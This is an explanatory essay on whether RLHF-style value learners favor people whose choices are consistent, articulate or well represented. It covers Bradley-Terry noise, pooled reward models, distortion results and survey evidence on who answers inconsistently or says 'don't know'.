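# Do value learners favor the people whose preferences are easiest to read?

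## How machines learn what people want, and three ways they could favor someone

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence, such as their choices, ratings and words, and then acts on what it has inferred. Dewey (2011) introduced the term in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey was worried about very capable agents built on reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward such an agent pursues may not match what anybody wants. LessWrong's *Value Learning* summarizes the alternative, in which designers give the agent a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that give every outcome a number for how good it is), each with a probability attached, rather than a single finished one. The probabilities shift as evidence comes in, and the agent takes the action with the best expected value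 across the pool. Somebody still has to tell the agent what counts as evidence, and what it learns depends heavily on that choice.

Shah (2018) points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that a machine that imitates people can at best match their performance, while one that has learned what they want could do better for them than they would do themselves. To learn this from their behavior, the machine needs some account of how people make mistakes. If a chess beginner loses her queen, for example, a value learner has to determine whether she meant to, whereas an imitator would just learn to lose queens.

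Dewey and Shah wrote about idealized agents. Today's value learners are more modest, and include chatbots trained on people's judgments of their answers, and recommender systems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many designers of recommenders have the system show users whatever they are most likely to engage with, and presume that users find this most rewarding.

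All of these systems depend on evidence of what people want, and some people supply better evidence than others. Some choose consistently, some explain themselves well, and some belong to groups that are well represented in the training data. The worry is that a system acting for many people will serve these people best. Its stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests its actions affect, also include people who never gave it any data.

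### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to fit a chatbot to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text, and train it further on good answers that people have written. Then they collect comparisons, in which an annotator (a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs) sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Picking is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer to write.

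Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and the developers adjust it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to score higher. It can then score answers that nobody has compared. In the final step, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior. Without the penalty, the chatbot may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.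 A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

In the usual setup, called pooling, developers put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model to it, without recording who made which comparison.

### How choices reveal preferences

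The assumption underneath is the Bradley-Terry model. Write u(a) for how much a person values answer a, and u(b) for answer b. Then the chance that she picks a over b is

P(a over b) = sigmoid(β × (u(a) − u(b))), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become nearly 100%, and large negative numbers become nearly 0%. The consistency parameter β measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the answer she values more approaches 100%.

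Two hypothetical annotators, Ana and Ben, both value answer a exactly one unit above answer b. Ana's β is 2, so she picks a with probability sigmoid(2), or about 88%. Ben's β is 0.5, so he picks a about 62% of the time. Their preferences are equally strong, but Ben's choices are noisier. If a system asks each of them five times, gets independent answers, and goes with the majority, it identifies Ana's preference correctly about 99% of the time and Ben's about 72%. It would need to ask Ben around 75 times to match the accuracy it gets by asking Ana five times.

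The basic version of the model leaves out β and so assumes that everyone is equally consistent. A system that pools Ana's and Ben's data on that assumption can treat his noise as a weaker preference. Liu and colleagues describe several research groups that give each annotator their own β. They add that even this may be too simple, since the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and erratic on others.

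Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list work that applies the formula beyond comparisons, to goal-directed behavior, explicitly stated rewards and ordinary language. They also criticize it, because people don't just err at random. The framing of a question sways them, they give losses too much weight, and they misjudge small and large probabilities. A single noise parameter captures none of this. A deeper problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, is that behavior alone can't rule out that a person is systematically acting against her own preferences. A general preference for simpler explanations doesn't settle the matter either. So a system can easily predict the choices of somebody who reliably picks what she will regret, and still easily misread what she wants. Most figures for how accurately a system reads people measure how well it predicts their choices, and treating them as a measure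 of how well it reads preferences assumes that people choose what they want.

### What makes a person easy to read

A person is legible to a learner if the learner can infer her preferences accurately from the evidence it has. Legibility depends on the learner as well as the person. A system that watches her shop might infer her preferences accurately even if one that reads her emails can't. The three main sources of legibility are consistency, articulateness and representation in the data.

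β is meant to capture consistency, which researchers check in practice by asking again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose repeating an item in a later session, rewording it without changing its meaning, and shuffling the order of the options. Someone with a real preference should mostly give the same answer. But two annotators can pass these tests while answering different questions. If one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will look very stable.

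When a system learns what people want from their language, how articulate they are matters. One person asks for a quiet laptop under $1,500 with a 14-inch screen for academic writing, while another asks for any laptop at all and admits to not knowing what they need. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) studied 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs and found that the way people asked was largely separate from the topic they asked about. About one in six requests in the largest collection were long messages with little usable information. Models gave these shorter, vaguer answers and didn't ask a clarifying question, although they did ask when requests came in another, equally underspecified style. This is an association. The logs don't record what each user really wanted, so they can't show that the same person would have done better by wording the same wish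 differently.

Representation in the data matters because a reward model with few comparisons from people like you predicts your preferences from those of people unlike you. PRISM is more diverse than most datasets of its kind, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) acknowledges that PRISM's participants are English-speaking crowdworkers and that only one African country and two South American countries are represented.

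A person can have one of these advantages and lack the others. A columnist might explain clearly that she wants blunt criticism from her chatbot but, when shown pairs of replies, pick the flattering one about half the time. She is articulate but inconsistent, so a system that relies on her explanation will learn different preferences from one that relies on her choices. A Senegalese farmer might answer consistently if asked, but nobody has asked him or anyone he knows. A system trained on American crowdworkers will predict that he wants what they want.

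In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices when it saw only a person's earlier choices, and 71% when it saw only their instructions. Both were modest improvements on the 65% it got right with no information about the person. Earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, instructions did for 28%, and there was no difference for 27%, so switching the kind of evidence can change who is easy to read.

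The sources of legibility aren't fully independent either. Some people in the experiment showed Allais-type patterns, which standard expected-utility theory rules out. For instance, they might prefer a sure prize to a larger risky one, then switch once both chances shrink by the same factor. Each additional such pattern was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 4.1 percentage points when learning from instructions and 2.6 points when learning from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but which their choices still partly convey. If so, Bradley-Terry noise is the wrong description of them, because they may know perfectly well what they want.

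### Accuracy, influence and benefit

If a system reads some people better than others, whether it favors them depends on what "favors" means, and it can mean three different things.

An accuracy gap is a difference in how well the learner predicts people's preferences, such as the difference between 99% for Ana and 72% for Ben. An influence gap is a difference in how much people's preferences affect the learner's decisions. Measuring it requires working out what the system would have done if a person had wanted something else. A benefit gap is a difference in how much people gain from the decisions, by their own judgment.

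How accurately a system predicts your preferences usually doesn't determine how much weight they get. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about pooled RLHF, assuming that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use. Under these assumptions, the trained model affects people's welfare exactly as if it drew one of the labelers at random for each question and followed that person's choice. Your weight depends on how many of the labels are yours. Someone who never labels has no direct influence, even if the system could predict all her choices, and Ben could outweigh Ana by doing ten times as many comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled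 labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, and that nobody should mistake the result for the preferences of society.

Developers can also tie influence to legibility on purpose. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The people they removed lost all their influence through a filtering rule, with no difference in predictive accuracy needed to bring it about. (Whether that is unfair is a further question, since an unclear preference might deserve less weight.)

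A person can also benefit without influencing what the system learns. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer answer a. If the system learns only from Ana, Ben still gets the answer he wants. Being hard to read harms people most when they want something unusual, because then the system can't learn what they want from anyone else.

A system may also read everyone's preferences accurately and still leave some people badly off. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers, then calculated how each would fare under several ways of combining those preferences. They measured benefit relative to choosing between the two answers at random. Benefits varied widely, and some people ended up below this baseline under pooled RLHF, under a random draw of whose preferences to follow, and even under the rule that maximized total welfare. Because the calculation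 treats the fitted preferences as correct, these people lost out because they disagreed with the others, not because their preferences were misread. Anyone who finds a benefit gap in a real system has to rule out disagreement as the cause before attributing the gap to legibility.

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a chatbot very slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can improve the chatbot more in the same time, and the paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. The paper didn't compare groups of people, but its result implies that higher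 accuracy for one group doesn't guarantee that group a better chatbot.

Some direct evidence about benefit comes from an experimental marketplace set up by Imas and colleagues (2025), in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that then bargained on their behalf. Outcomes varied more than when people bargained with each other, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Ellis and Huang interpret the experiment as showing that differences in how well people state their preferences affect their economic results. That seems plausible, but a prompt can also win a better deal by making the agent a tougher negotiator, without telling it anything more about what the person wants. The wider spread of outcomes isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

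The question is whether people whose preferences are easier to read get more accurate predictions, whether that accuracy gives them more influence, whether either benefits them, and how much of the difference survives each step. Few studies measure differences in accuracy, influence and benefit together, probably partly because of what the field rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same name) observes that researchers mostly judge these methods by performance on specific skills, and much less by how well the results match particular values. Ellis and Huang measured accuracy but gave each person a separate agent, so nobody competed for influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated benefit but set aside the problem of estimating preferences. The evidence for or against favoritism therefore has to be assembled from studies of different people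 doing different tasks, and a strong result at one step can't make up for a missing result at the next.

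## How inconsistent choices come to look like weak preferences

Ben, the noisier annotator in the earlier example, has a consistency parameter (β) of 0.5 and values answer a one unit above answer b, so he picks a about 62% of the time. Carla, a third hypothetical annotator, is as consistent as Ana (β = 2) but values answer a only a quarter of a unit above b, so she also picks a about 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β and the utility difference appear only as a product, which is 0.5 for both Ben and Carla. A system could not tell them apart even if each compared these two answers a million times, although Ben loses four times as much utility as Carla when given b instead of a.

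Asking about more answers helps only partly. The system can learn that Ben's utility gap between a and b is twice his gap between b and c, because his β is the same in both comparisons. But if all of Ben's utilities were ten times larger and his β ten times smaller, his choice probabilities would stay the same. Liu and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged. So comparisons reveal a person's utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. That is enough to serve one person well, but a system acting for both Ben and Carla needs a common unit to weigh his preferences against hers.

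### The same problem in economics

Economists who study how people choose between products or travel routes call this consistency "scale". Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, describe the standard setup. A traveler gives some weight to each attribute of a route, such as its cost and duration, and a scale parameter multiplies all the weights. The scale is smaller when the choices are noisier. Analysts often say that they set the scale to 1, which Hess and Rose regard as another way of saying that they can only estimate the product of the scale and the weights. An analyst who fits separate models to two groups of shoppers and finds larger weights in one might conclude that this group cares more about price, when its members only answered the survey more carefully.

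Some economists have tried to estimate scale separately anyway. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) fits ten datasets with a model that gives each consumer their own scale as well as their own tastes. It responds to an argument that much of what looks like variation in taste is really variation in how randomly people choose. Hess and Rose call such attempts misguided. If only scale varies between people, all the weights rise and fall together from one person to the next, but the same pattern appears if some people care more about everything. A model with a separate scale term may fit the data better, but Hess and Rose attribute the improvement to its more flexible statistical distribution. In other words, a strong enough assumption about how tastes vary will produce an estimate of scale, but that estimate comes from the assumption rather than from people's choices.

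To separate noise from taste, an analyst needs information from outside the choices. Hess and Rose accept work that ties scale to something measurable about the respondent or the survey, as Swait and Louviere did in 1993, though they warn that it can still confuse noise with unmodeled differences in taste. They also accept models with a second kind of measurement that depends on scale. (Response times, which come up later, could play this role.)

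Money is another possible standard of comparison. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers people who choose between allocations that come with payments. Because the system knows the size of each payment, it can estimate a person's β from how strongly her choices respond to extra money. This works only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If a dollar means more to a poorer person, her choices respond more strongly to payments, so the system overestimates her consistency and underestimates how much she cares about everything else.

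### What pooling does to noisy people

Suppose that developers pool comparisons of two answers, X and Y, from several groups of people. Group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons, has consistency β_g, and values X above Y by d_g, which is negative if the group prefers Y. The share of all choices that go to X is

p = sum over groups of w_g × sigmoid(β_g × d_g).

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write the pooled rate in almost the same way, but they give all annotators the same noise parameter and set it to 1 for simplicity.

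The reward model has no record of the groups and must give X and Y one score each. Call the gap between the two scores r. Training chooses the r that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximizing

p × log(sigmoid(r)) + (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(r)).

The slope of this expression with respect to r is p − sigmoid(r), so the maximum lies where

sigmoid(r) = sum over groups of w_g × sigmoid(β_g × d_g).

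The fitted gap reproduces the pooled choice rate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a more general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For any number of answers, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice rates come closest to the observed ones, whatever process produced the data. The sigmoid merges each person's noise and strength of preference into a single probability before the averaging happens.

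In a hypothetical population, 40% of people prefer X and choose consistently, with β × d equal to 3, so they pick X about 95% of the time. The other 60% prefer Y but choose noisily, with β × d equal to 0.5 in Y's direction, so they pick X about 38% of the time. The pooled rate for X is 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.378, or about 0.61, and the fitted gap r is about 0.44 in favor of X. The chatbot learns to favor X even though most people prefer Y. With these numbers, it favors X whenever the consistent group makes up more than about 21% of the population.

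This is compatible with Wojtowicz and colleagues' result that a pooled model acts as if it followed the choice of a randomly drawn labeler. Each label counts equally, but a noisy person's labels partly cancel out. Compared with someone who chooses by coin toss, each member of the consistent group adds 0.45 of a label to X's side and each member of the noisy group adds 0.12 to Y's, so one consistent person counts as much as about 3.7 noisy ones.

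This advantage has a ceiling, because even a perfectly consistent person adds only half a label. The ceiling can hurt people with strong preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a third of people strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average reward than medium ones, but training on the pooled comparisons ranks medium first. So pooling doesn't always favor the people with the largest product of consistency and strength.

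Developers can also increase the advantage of consistent people before training starts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent deployments reduce the judgments on each pair of answers to a majority verdict and discard the rest as noise. If three randomly chosen people from the 40/60 population judged each pair, the share of verdicts for X would rise from 61% to 66%.

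Halpern and colleagues also explain that, with more than two answers, pooled training ranks the answers by their Borda scores if data is unlimited and the reward model is fully flexible. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. An annotator who chooses almost at random picks each answer about 50% of the time, so she barely affects the ranking.

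### One dataset, two right answers

Whether the chatbot should favor X depends on why the 60% choose noisily. The table shows two populations that produce exactly the same choices.

| | The 60% are noisy | The 60% are nearly indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (β) of the 40% | 3 | 3 |
| How much the 40% prefer X | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency (β) of the 60% | 0.5 | 3 |
| How much the 60% prefer Y | 1 | 1/6 |
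| Pooled share of choices for X | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Average utility of X minus that of Y | −0.2 | +0.3 |

If the 60% are noisy, everyone cares equally about the outcome and Y is better on average. Pooling then picks the wrong answer because the majority is hard to read. If the 60% are nearly indifferent, X is better on average, and a utilitarian would side with the 40%. Someone who counts each person's preference equally, however strong, will favor Y in both populations. Recording who made each comparison wouldn't show which population the system is dealing with, because each person's choice rates are the same in both.

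The products differ by a factor of six, and which option is better depends on how much of that difference comes from consistency. Y is better if the 40% are more than four times as consistent as the 60%, and X is better if the ratio is lower. So developers would need at least a rough measurement of consistency, and knowing only that one group is noisier wouldn't be enough.

A natural fix is to fit a separate reward to each person and then average the rewards. Shirali and colleagues suggest a version of this for different types of user, and the rule that maximizes total welfare in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework also averages individual preferences. But the choice models in both papers have no personal β, so a system would recover only the product of each person's β and preference strength. In the 40/60 example the average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, and X wins again. One consistent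 person now counts as much as six noisy ones, up from 3.7 under pooling, and the consistent group needs only about 14% of the population to win. This average gives exactly the right weights if the 60% really are indifferent, but if they are noisy it's worse than pooling, which limits each person's influence to half a label.

### What has to be the same for everyone

Theorists avoid the ambiguity by assuming that something is the same for everyone. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) assumes that everyone has the same utilities, so any difference in choice rates must come from consistency. Its method recovers the ratio of one person's β to another's without extra calibration data. The paper tests the method on people's advice to an agent about which action to take, where a shared standard of good advice is plausible.

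The same assumption can fail badly for matters of taste. If developers fitted a shared-utility model to the 40/60 data and ruled out negative values of β, the best fit would give everyone in the majority a β of zero, which treats their labels as random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also assumes one shared set of rewards but lets β run from −1 to 1, so a worker can be reliably wrong. That model fits the 40/60 data equally well whether it treats the 40% as reliable and the 60% as slightly perverse, or the 60% as weakly reliable and the 40% as very perverse. Both readings are wrong, because the two groups want different things.

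Other researchers let utilities differ and hold consistency fixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that the standard approach attributes departures from a single utility function to noisy or inconsistent feedback. They study what goes wrong when the real cause is something the learner can't see. Shirali and colleagues, building partly on this work, give each type of user a different reward function but have everyone follow the same choice rule. They prove that even then, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which answer has the highest average reward if there are at least two answers and two types of user.

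If developers have enough pairs of comparisons that they know came from the same person, they can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct the pooled fit. They can correct it further with labels from every type of user. Shirali and colleagues tested this by relabeling a public dataset with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and mid-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. None of the simulated types was inherently noisier than the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help people like Ben.

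One of their examples shows how much the level of noise matters even when it is the same for everyone. Two equally common types of user value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, but pooled training ranks the first answer above it. Doubling everyone's noise puts the second answer on top. The first type prefers the first answer to the second by five units, and the second type prefers the second by six. When people are very consistent, both preferences produce nearly unanimous choices, so the extra unit hardly counts, but with more noise it has a larger effect on how often people choose each answer.

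### How much welfare the missing information costs

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. The distortion of a method is the best average utility that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues let utilities vary freely between 0 and 1 but give everyone the same β. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

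(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 1.66 at β = 3 and 5.0 at β = 10. So when people choose very consistently, as at β = 10, a method may achieve only a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that as β grows, people's choices follow the order of their utilities more consistently, but in the limit those choices carry no information about intensity. Someone who always picks her favorite might care a great deal or hardly at all. When everyone has the same β, wavering is evidence of a weak preference, and a system is right to treat it that way. This is the strongest theoretical case for letting wavering people count for less, but it depends entirely on everyone having the same β.

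Gölz and colleagues find that the training method matters too. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. Ordinary RLHF does worse. When developers require the chatbot to stay close to its original behavior, as they do in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

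A 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, shares an author with the original paper but is more favorable to RLHF. They analyze a version of RLHF that limits extreme reward scores, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original chatbot tends to give. Without the mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. According to the lay summary, RLHF can then produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That is fair when β is small, but when β is large, even the best possible guarantee is poor.

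Neither paper covers people who differ in consistency, and for ordinary RLHF this difference can remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose 1% of people prefer X and nearly always choose it, while 99% prefer Y just as strongly but choose it only 50.25% of the time. Pooling everyone's choices favors X, although Y would give 99 times the average utility. Real people are presumably never this noisy about something they care about so much, but the example shows that the guarantees are no reason to stop worrying about differences in legibility.

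Brodkey and colleagues address the worry more directly by seeking good results within each of several overlapping groups of users at once. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Their welfare guarantee again assumes a shared β. They also simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the experiment can't show how a group would fare if its members' real choices were noisier than other people's.

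### When noise makes people easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, question whether inconsistent people are hard to read. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. A learner that knew exactly how each simulated person deviated from rationality tried to infer that person's rewards from up to 30 steps of behavior. For seven of the eight kinds, the learner did better at some degree of irrationality than it did with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias modeled on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people perceive gains and losses, which is one of the best-documented biases in real people.

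Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with drivers. A perfectly rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, so her behavior doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which does reveal it. Chan and colleagues also prove that behavior with random noise can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behavior. This fits the distortion results, where noise also reveals how much people care.

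The advantage depends on having the right model of the person. When the learner treated systematically biased people as noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, finds that a simple noise model can approximate many known biases if the learner estimates β instead of assuming a value.

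A system could infer from Ben's wavering how strongly he prefers answer a, but only if it already knew that his β was 0.5. Otherwise, it can't distinguish him from Carla.

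## Who answers inconsistently, and who does not answer

Ana and Ben are hypothetical. If real people who waver like Ben are equally common across ages and incomes, discounting their answers reduces some individuals' influence but doesn't disadvantage any recognizable group. If they are mostly older or poorer, discounting takes influence away from older or poorer people, even when the rule never mentions age or income. The same is true of people who don't answer at all. Economists have measured inconsistency in the general public, and political scientists have measured how often people don't answer.

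### Contradictions on a budget line

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose a position on a line on a graph, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. A computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. Participants received real money for one randomly chosen round. The slope of the line changed from round to round, so gaining a red point sometimes meant giving up more than one blue point and sometimes less.

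This task has no correct answer. A cautious person might split her points evenly, while a gambler might put everything in the account that offers more points. The experiment tests only whether all of a person's choices could come from a single utility function. Suppose that one line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red points, and a participant takes 20 blue and 40 red when she could have had 40 blue and 30 red. She turned down an option that is better than 40 blue and 20 red, so her choice implies that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red. Another line runs from 50 blue to 100 red, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red when she could have had 30 blue and 40 red, which implies the opposite preference.

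The consistency score is the fraction of their original size to which all the budgets must shrink for such contradictions to disappear. In this example it is 0.80. The participants averaged 0.881, and 23% of them never contradicted themselves. Choi and colleagues also simulated people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659.

With other background characteristics held constant, women scored 2.4 points lower than men on a scale of 0 to 100, and the least educated scored 2.6 points lower than the most educated. The gap between the lowest and highest income groups was 3.3 points, and people over 50 scored about 5 points lower than people under 35.

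These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. *Decisionmaking Quality* (Silverman 2015), a set of slides by one of the experimenters, gives a standard deviation of 14 points for the scores. The income gap is about a quarter of that, and the age gap a little over a third. All the background characteristics together explain about 7% of the variation in scores. The median woman scored 0.928 and the median participant 0.930, so the lower average for women comes mostly from a minority with very low scores.

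A person can score high on consistency and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, even when blue points are expensive, is perfectly consistent but often gets a plainly worse gamble than she could have. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that also penalizes such choices, and which groups look inconsistent depends partly on which score is used. On the stricter score, according to Silverman's figures, the education gap grows to 6 points and the age gap to about 8, while the gaps for sex and income shrink to between 1 and 2 points and are no longer statistically significant.

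The experiment also linked consistency to wealth. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, the household had 15 to 19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. The link barely changed when Choi and colleagues also adjusted for past income and risk tolerance. If the link reflects a general ability to make decisions, a system that discounts inconsistent people takes influence from people who are already worse off. But the main estimate comes from 517 households and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to over 30%. Managing more money might also make people more practiced at this kind of choice.

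### The same people at the supermarket

If inconsistency is a lasting trait, the same people will lose out with every system that gives less weight to inconsistent choices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a trait in 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers completed a version of the budget-line task, and the researchers also calculated a consistency score from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. In the experiment, 77% of customers chose as if they were at least roughly maximizing a utility function, but only 23% did in the supermarket. The two scores were uncorrelated, and customers who met this standard in one setting were no more likely to meet it in the other.

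Consistency scores agreed more closely when the tasks were similar. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. An annotator who is inconsistent when comparing chatbot answers might therefore also be inconsistent in other on-screen rating tasks, even if her shopping choices are consistent.

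The correlation may be missing partly because the supermarket score is a poor measure. A shopper's score in one year barely predicts her score in another, with correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 between different pairs of years. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error may contribute, particularly because they had to reconstruct each shopper's budget from her purchases. When they made stronger assumptions about people's tastes, the correlations within the supermarket data rose substantially, but the correlation between the supermarket and experimental scores stayed near zero.

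Practice seems to make people more consistent. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, and people in the experiment did better in the second half than in the first. Sex, income, education and age had little or no effect on the consistency score in either setting, so the Dutch gaps didn't reappear. If practice does make people consistent, a system's heaviest users will tend to be the easiest to read, whatever group they belong to.

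### People who say "don't know"

The political scientist Berinsky argues that polls suffer from "exclusion bias" because they leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know where they stand, according to *Silent Voices* (2005), a review of his book of the same name. He questions whether polls are the most equal form of political participation, though they can look that way because answering a question takes no money and little effort.

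The largest body of evidence on who does not answer comes from *Income inequality and opinion expression gap in the American public* (Yildirim and Bulut, 2022), which combined 596 surveys from 1960 to 2015. The surveys asked nearly 700,000 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and about 11% said "don't know" or gave no opinion. The figure was 15.5% among people with low income and little education, compared with 8% among people with high income and a lot of education. With education and other characteristics held constant, people in the top quarter of incomes were 35% less likely to give a non-answer than people in the bottom quarter. The income gap was about as large among college graduates as among people who had only finished high school. It began to narrow in the late 1990s, mainly because rich people started to say "don't know" more often.

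Women and people who weren't white were also more likely not to answer, while older people were less likely. In the Dutch experiment older people were the least consistent, so a system could have trouble learning their preferences from their choices even though they are more willing to answer. Poorer people were both less consistent and more likely not to answer.

Missing answers can distort poll results. Yildirim and Bulut used a statistical model to fill them in, and found that poorer people gave noticeably more priority to health, education and civil liberties than the raw answers suggested. Their method assumes that people who don't answer would have answered like people with similar characteristics who did, so it will miss the views of people who stay silent because their views are unusual. They also describe a 2002 finding by Berinsky that poorer Americans were less likely to offer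 opinions on welfare policy, which made the public look more conservative on the issue than it was.

All this matters more if people who say "don't know" do have opinions, and Laurison (2015) argues in *The willingness to state an opinion* that many of them do. In two large, representative American surveys, poorer people said "don't know" to political questions more often, even after he adjusted for education, measured cognitive ability and how cooperative they were in the interview. The income gap was much wider for political questions than for others. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, he suggests that many poorer people feel politics is for somebody else and that they aren't entitled to an opinion on it. His explanation fits the pattern, although the adjustments can't rule out that richer people have simply thought more about politics. People may also skip a question because it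 is sensitive. In a survey that *Silent Voices or More than a Feeling* analyzes, people skipped fewer than 1% of questions on average, but 6% of them skipped the one about the January 6th insurrectionists.

People also sometimes answer without having an opinion. Laurison cites experiments in which offering a "don't know" option led an extra 20 to 25% of people to choose it, and others in which 25 to 30% of people gave opinions on issues that were obscure or didn't exist. So the design of a question partly determines whether a person without a clear view declines to answer or gives an unreliable answer. If a rating task has no "unsure" button, people who would have pressed it have to pick something else, and some of them will answer inconsistently.

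### Inconsistency in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items, and called them inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent. A robustness check on 43,933 pairs gives 55%, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs, so the rate depends heavily on the counting method. Many of the 136 may not be real inconsistencies, because only 65 involved the same answer from the chatbot. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better than another.

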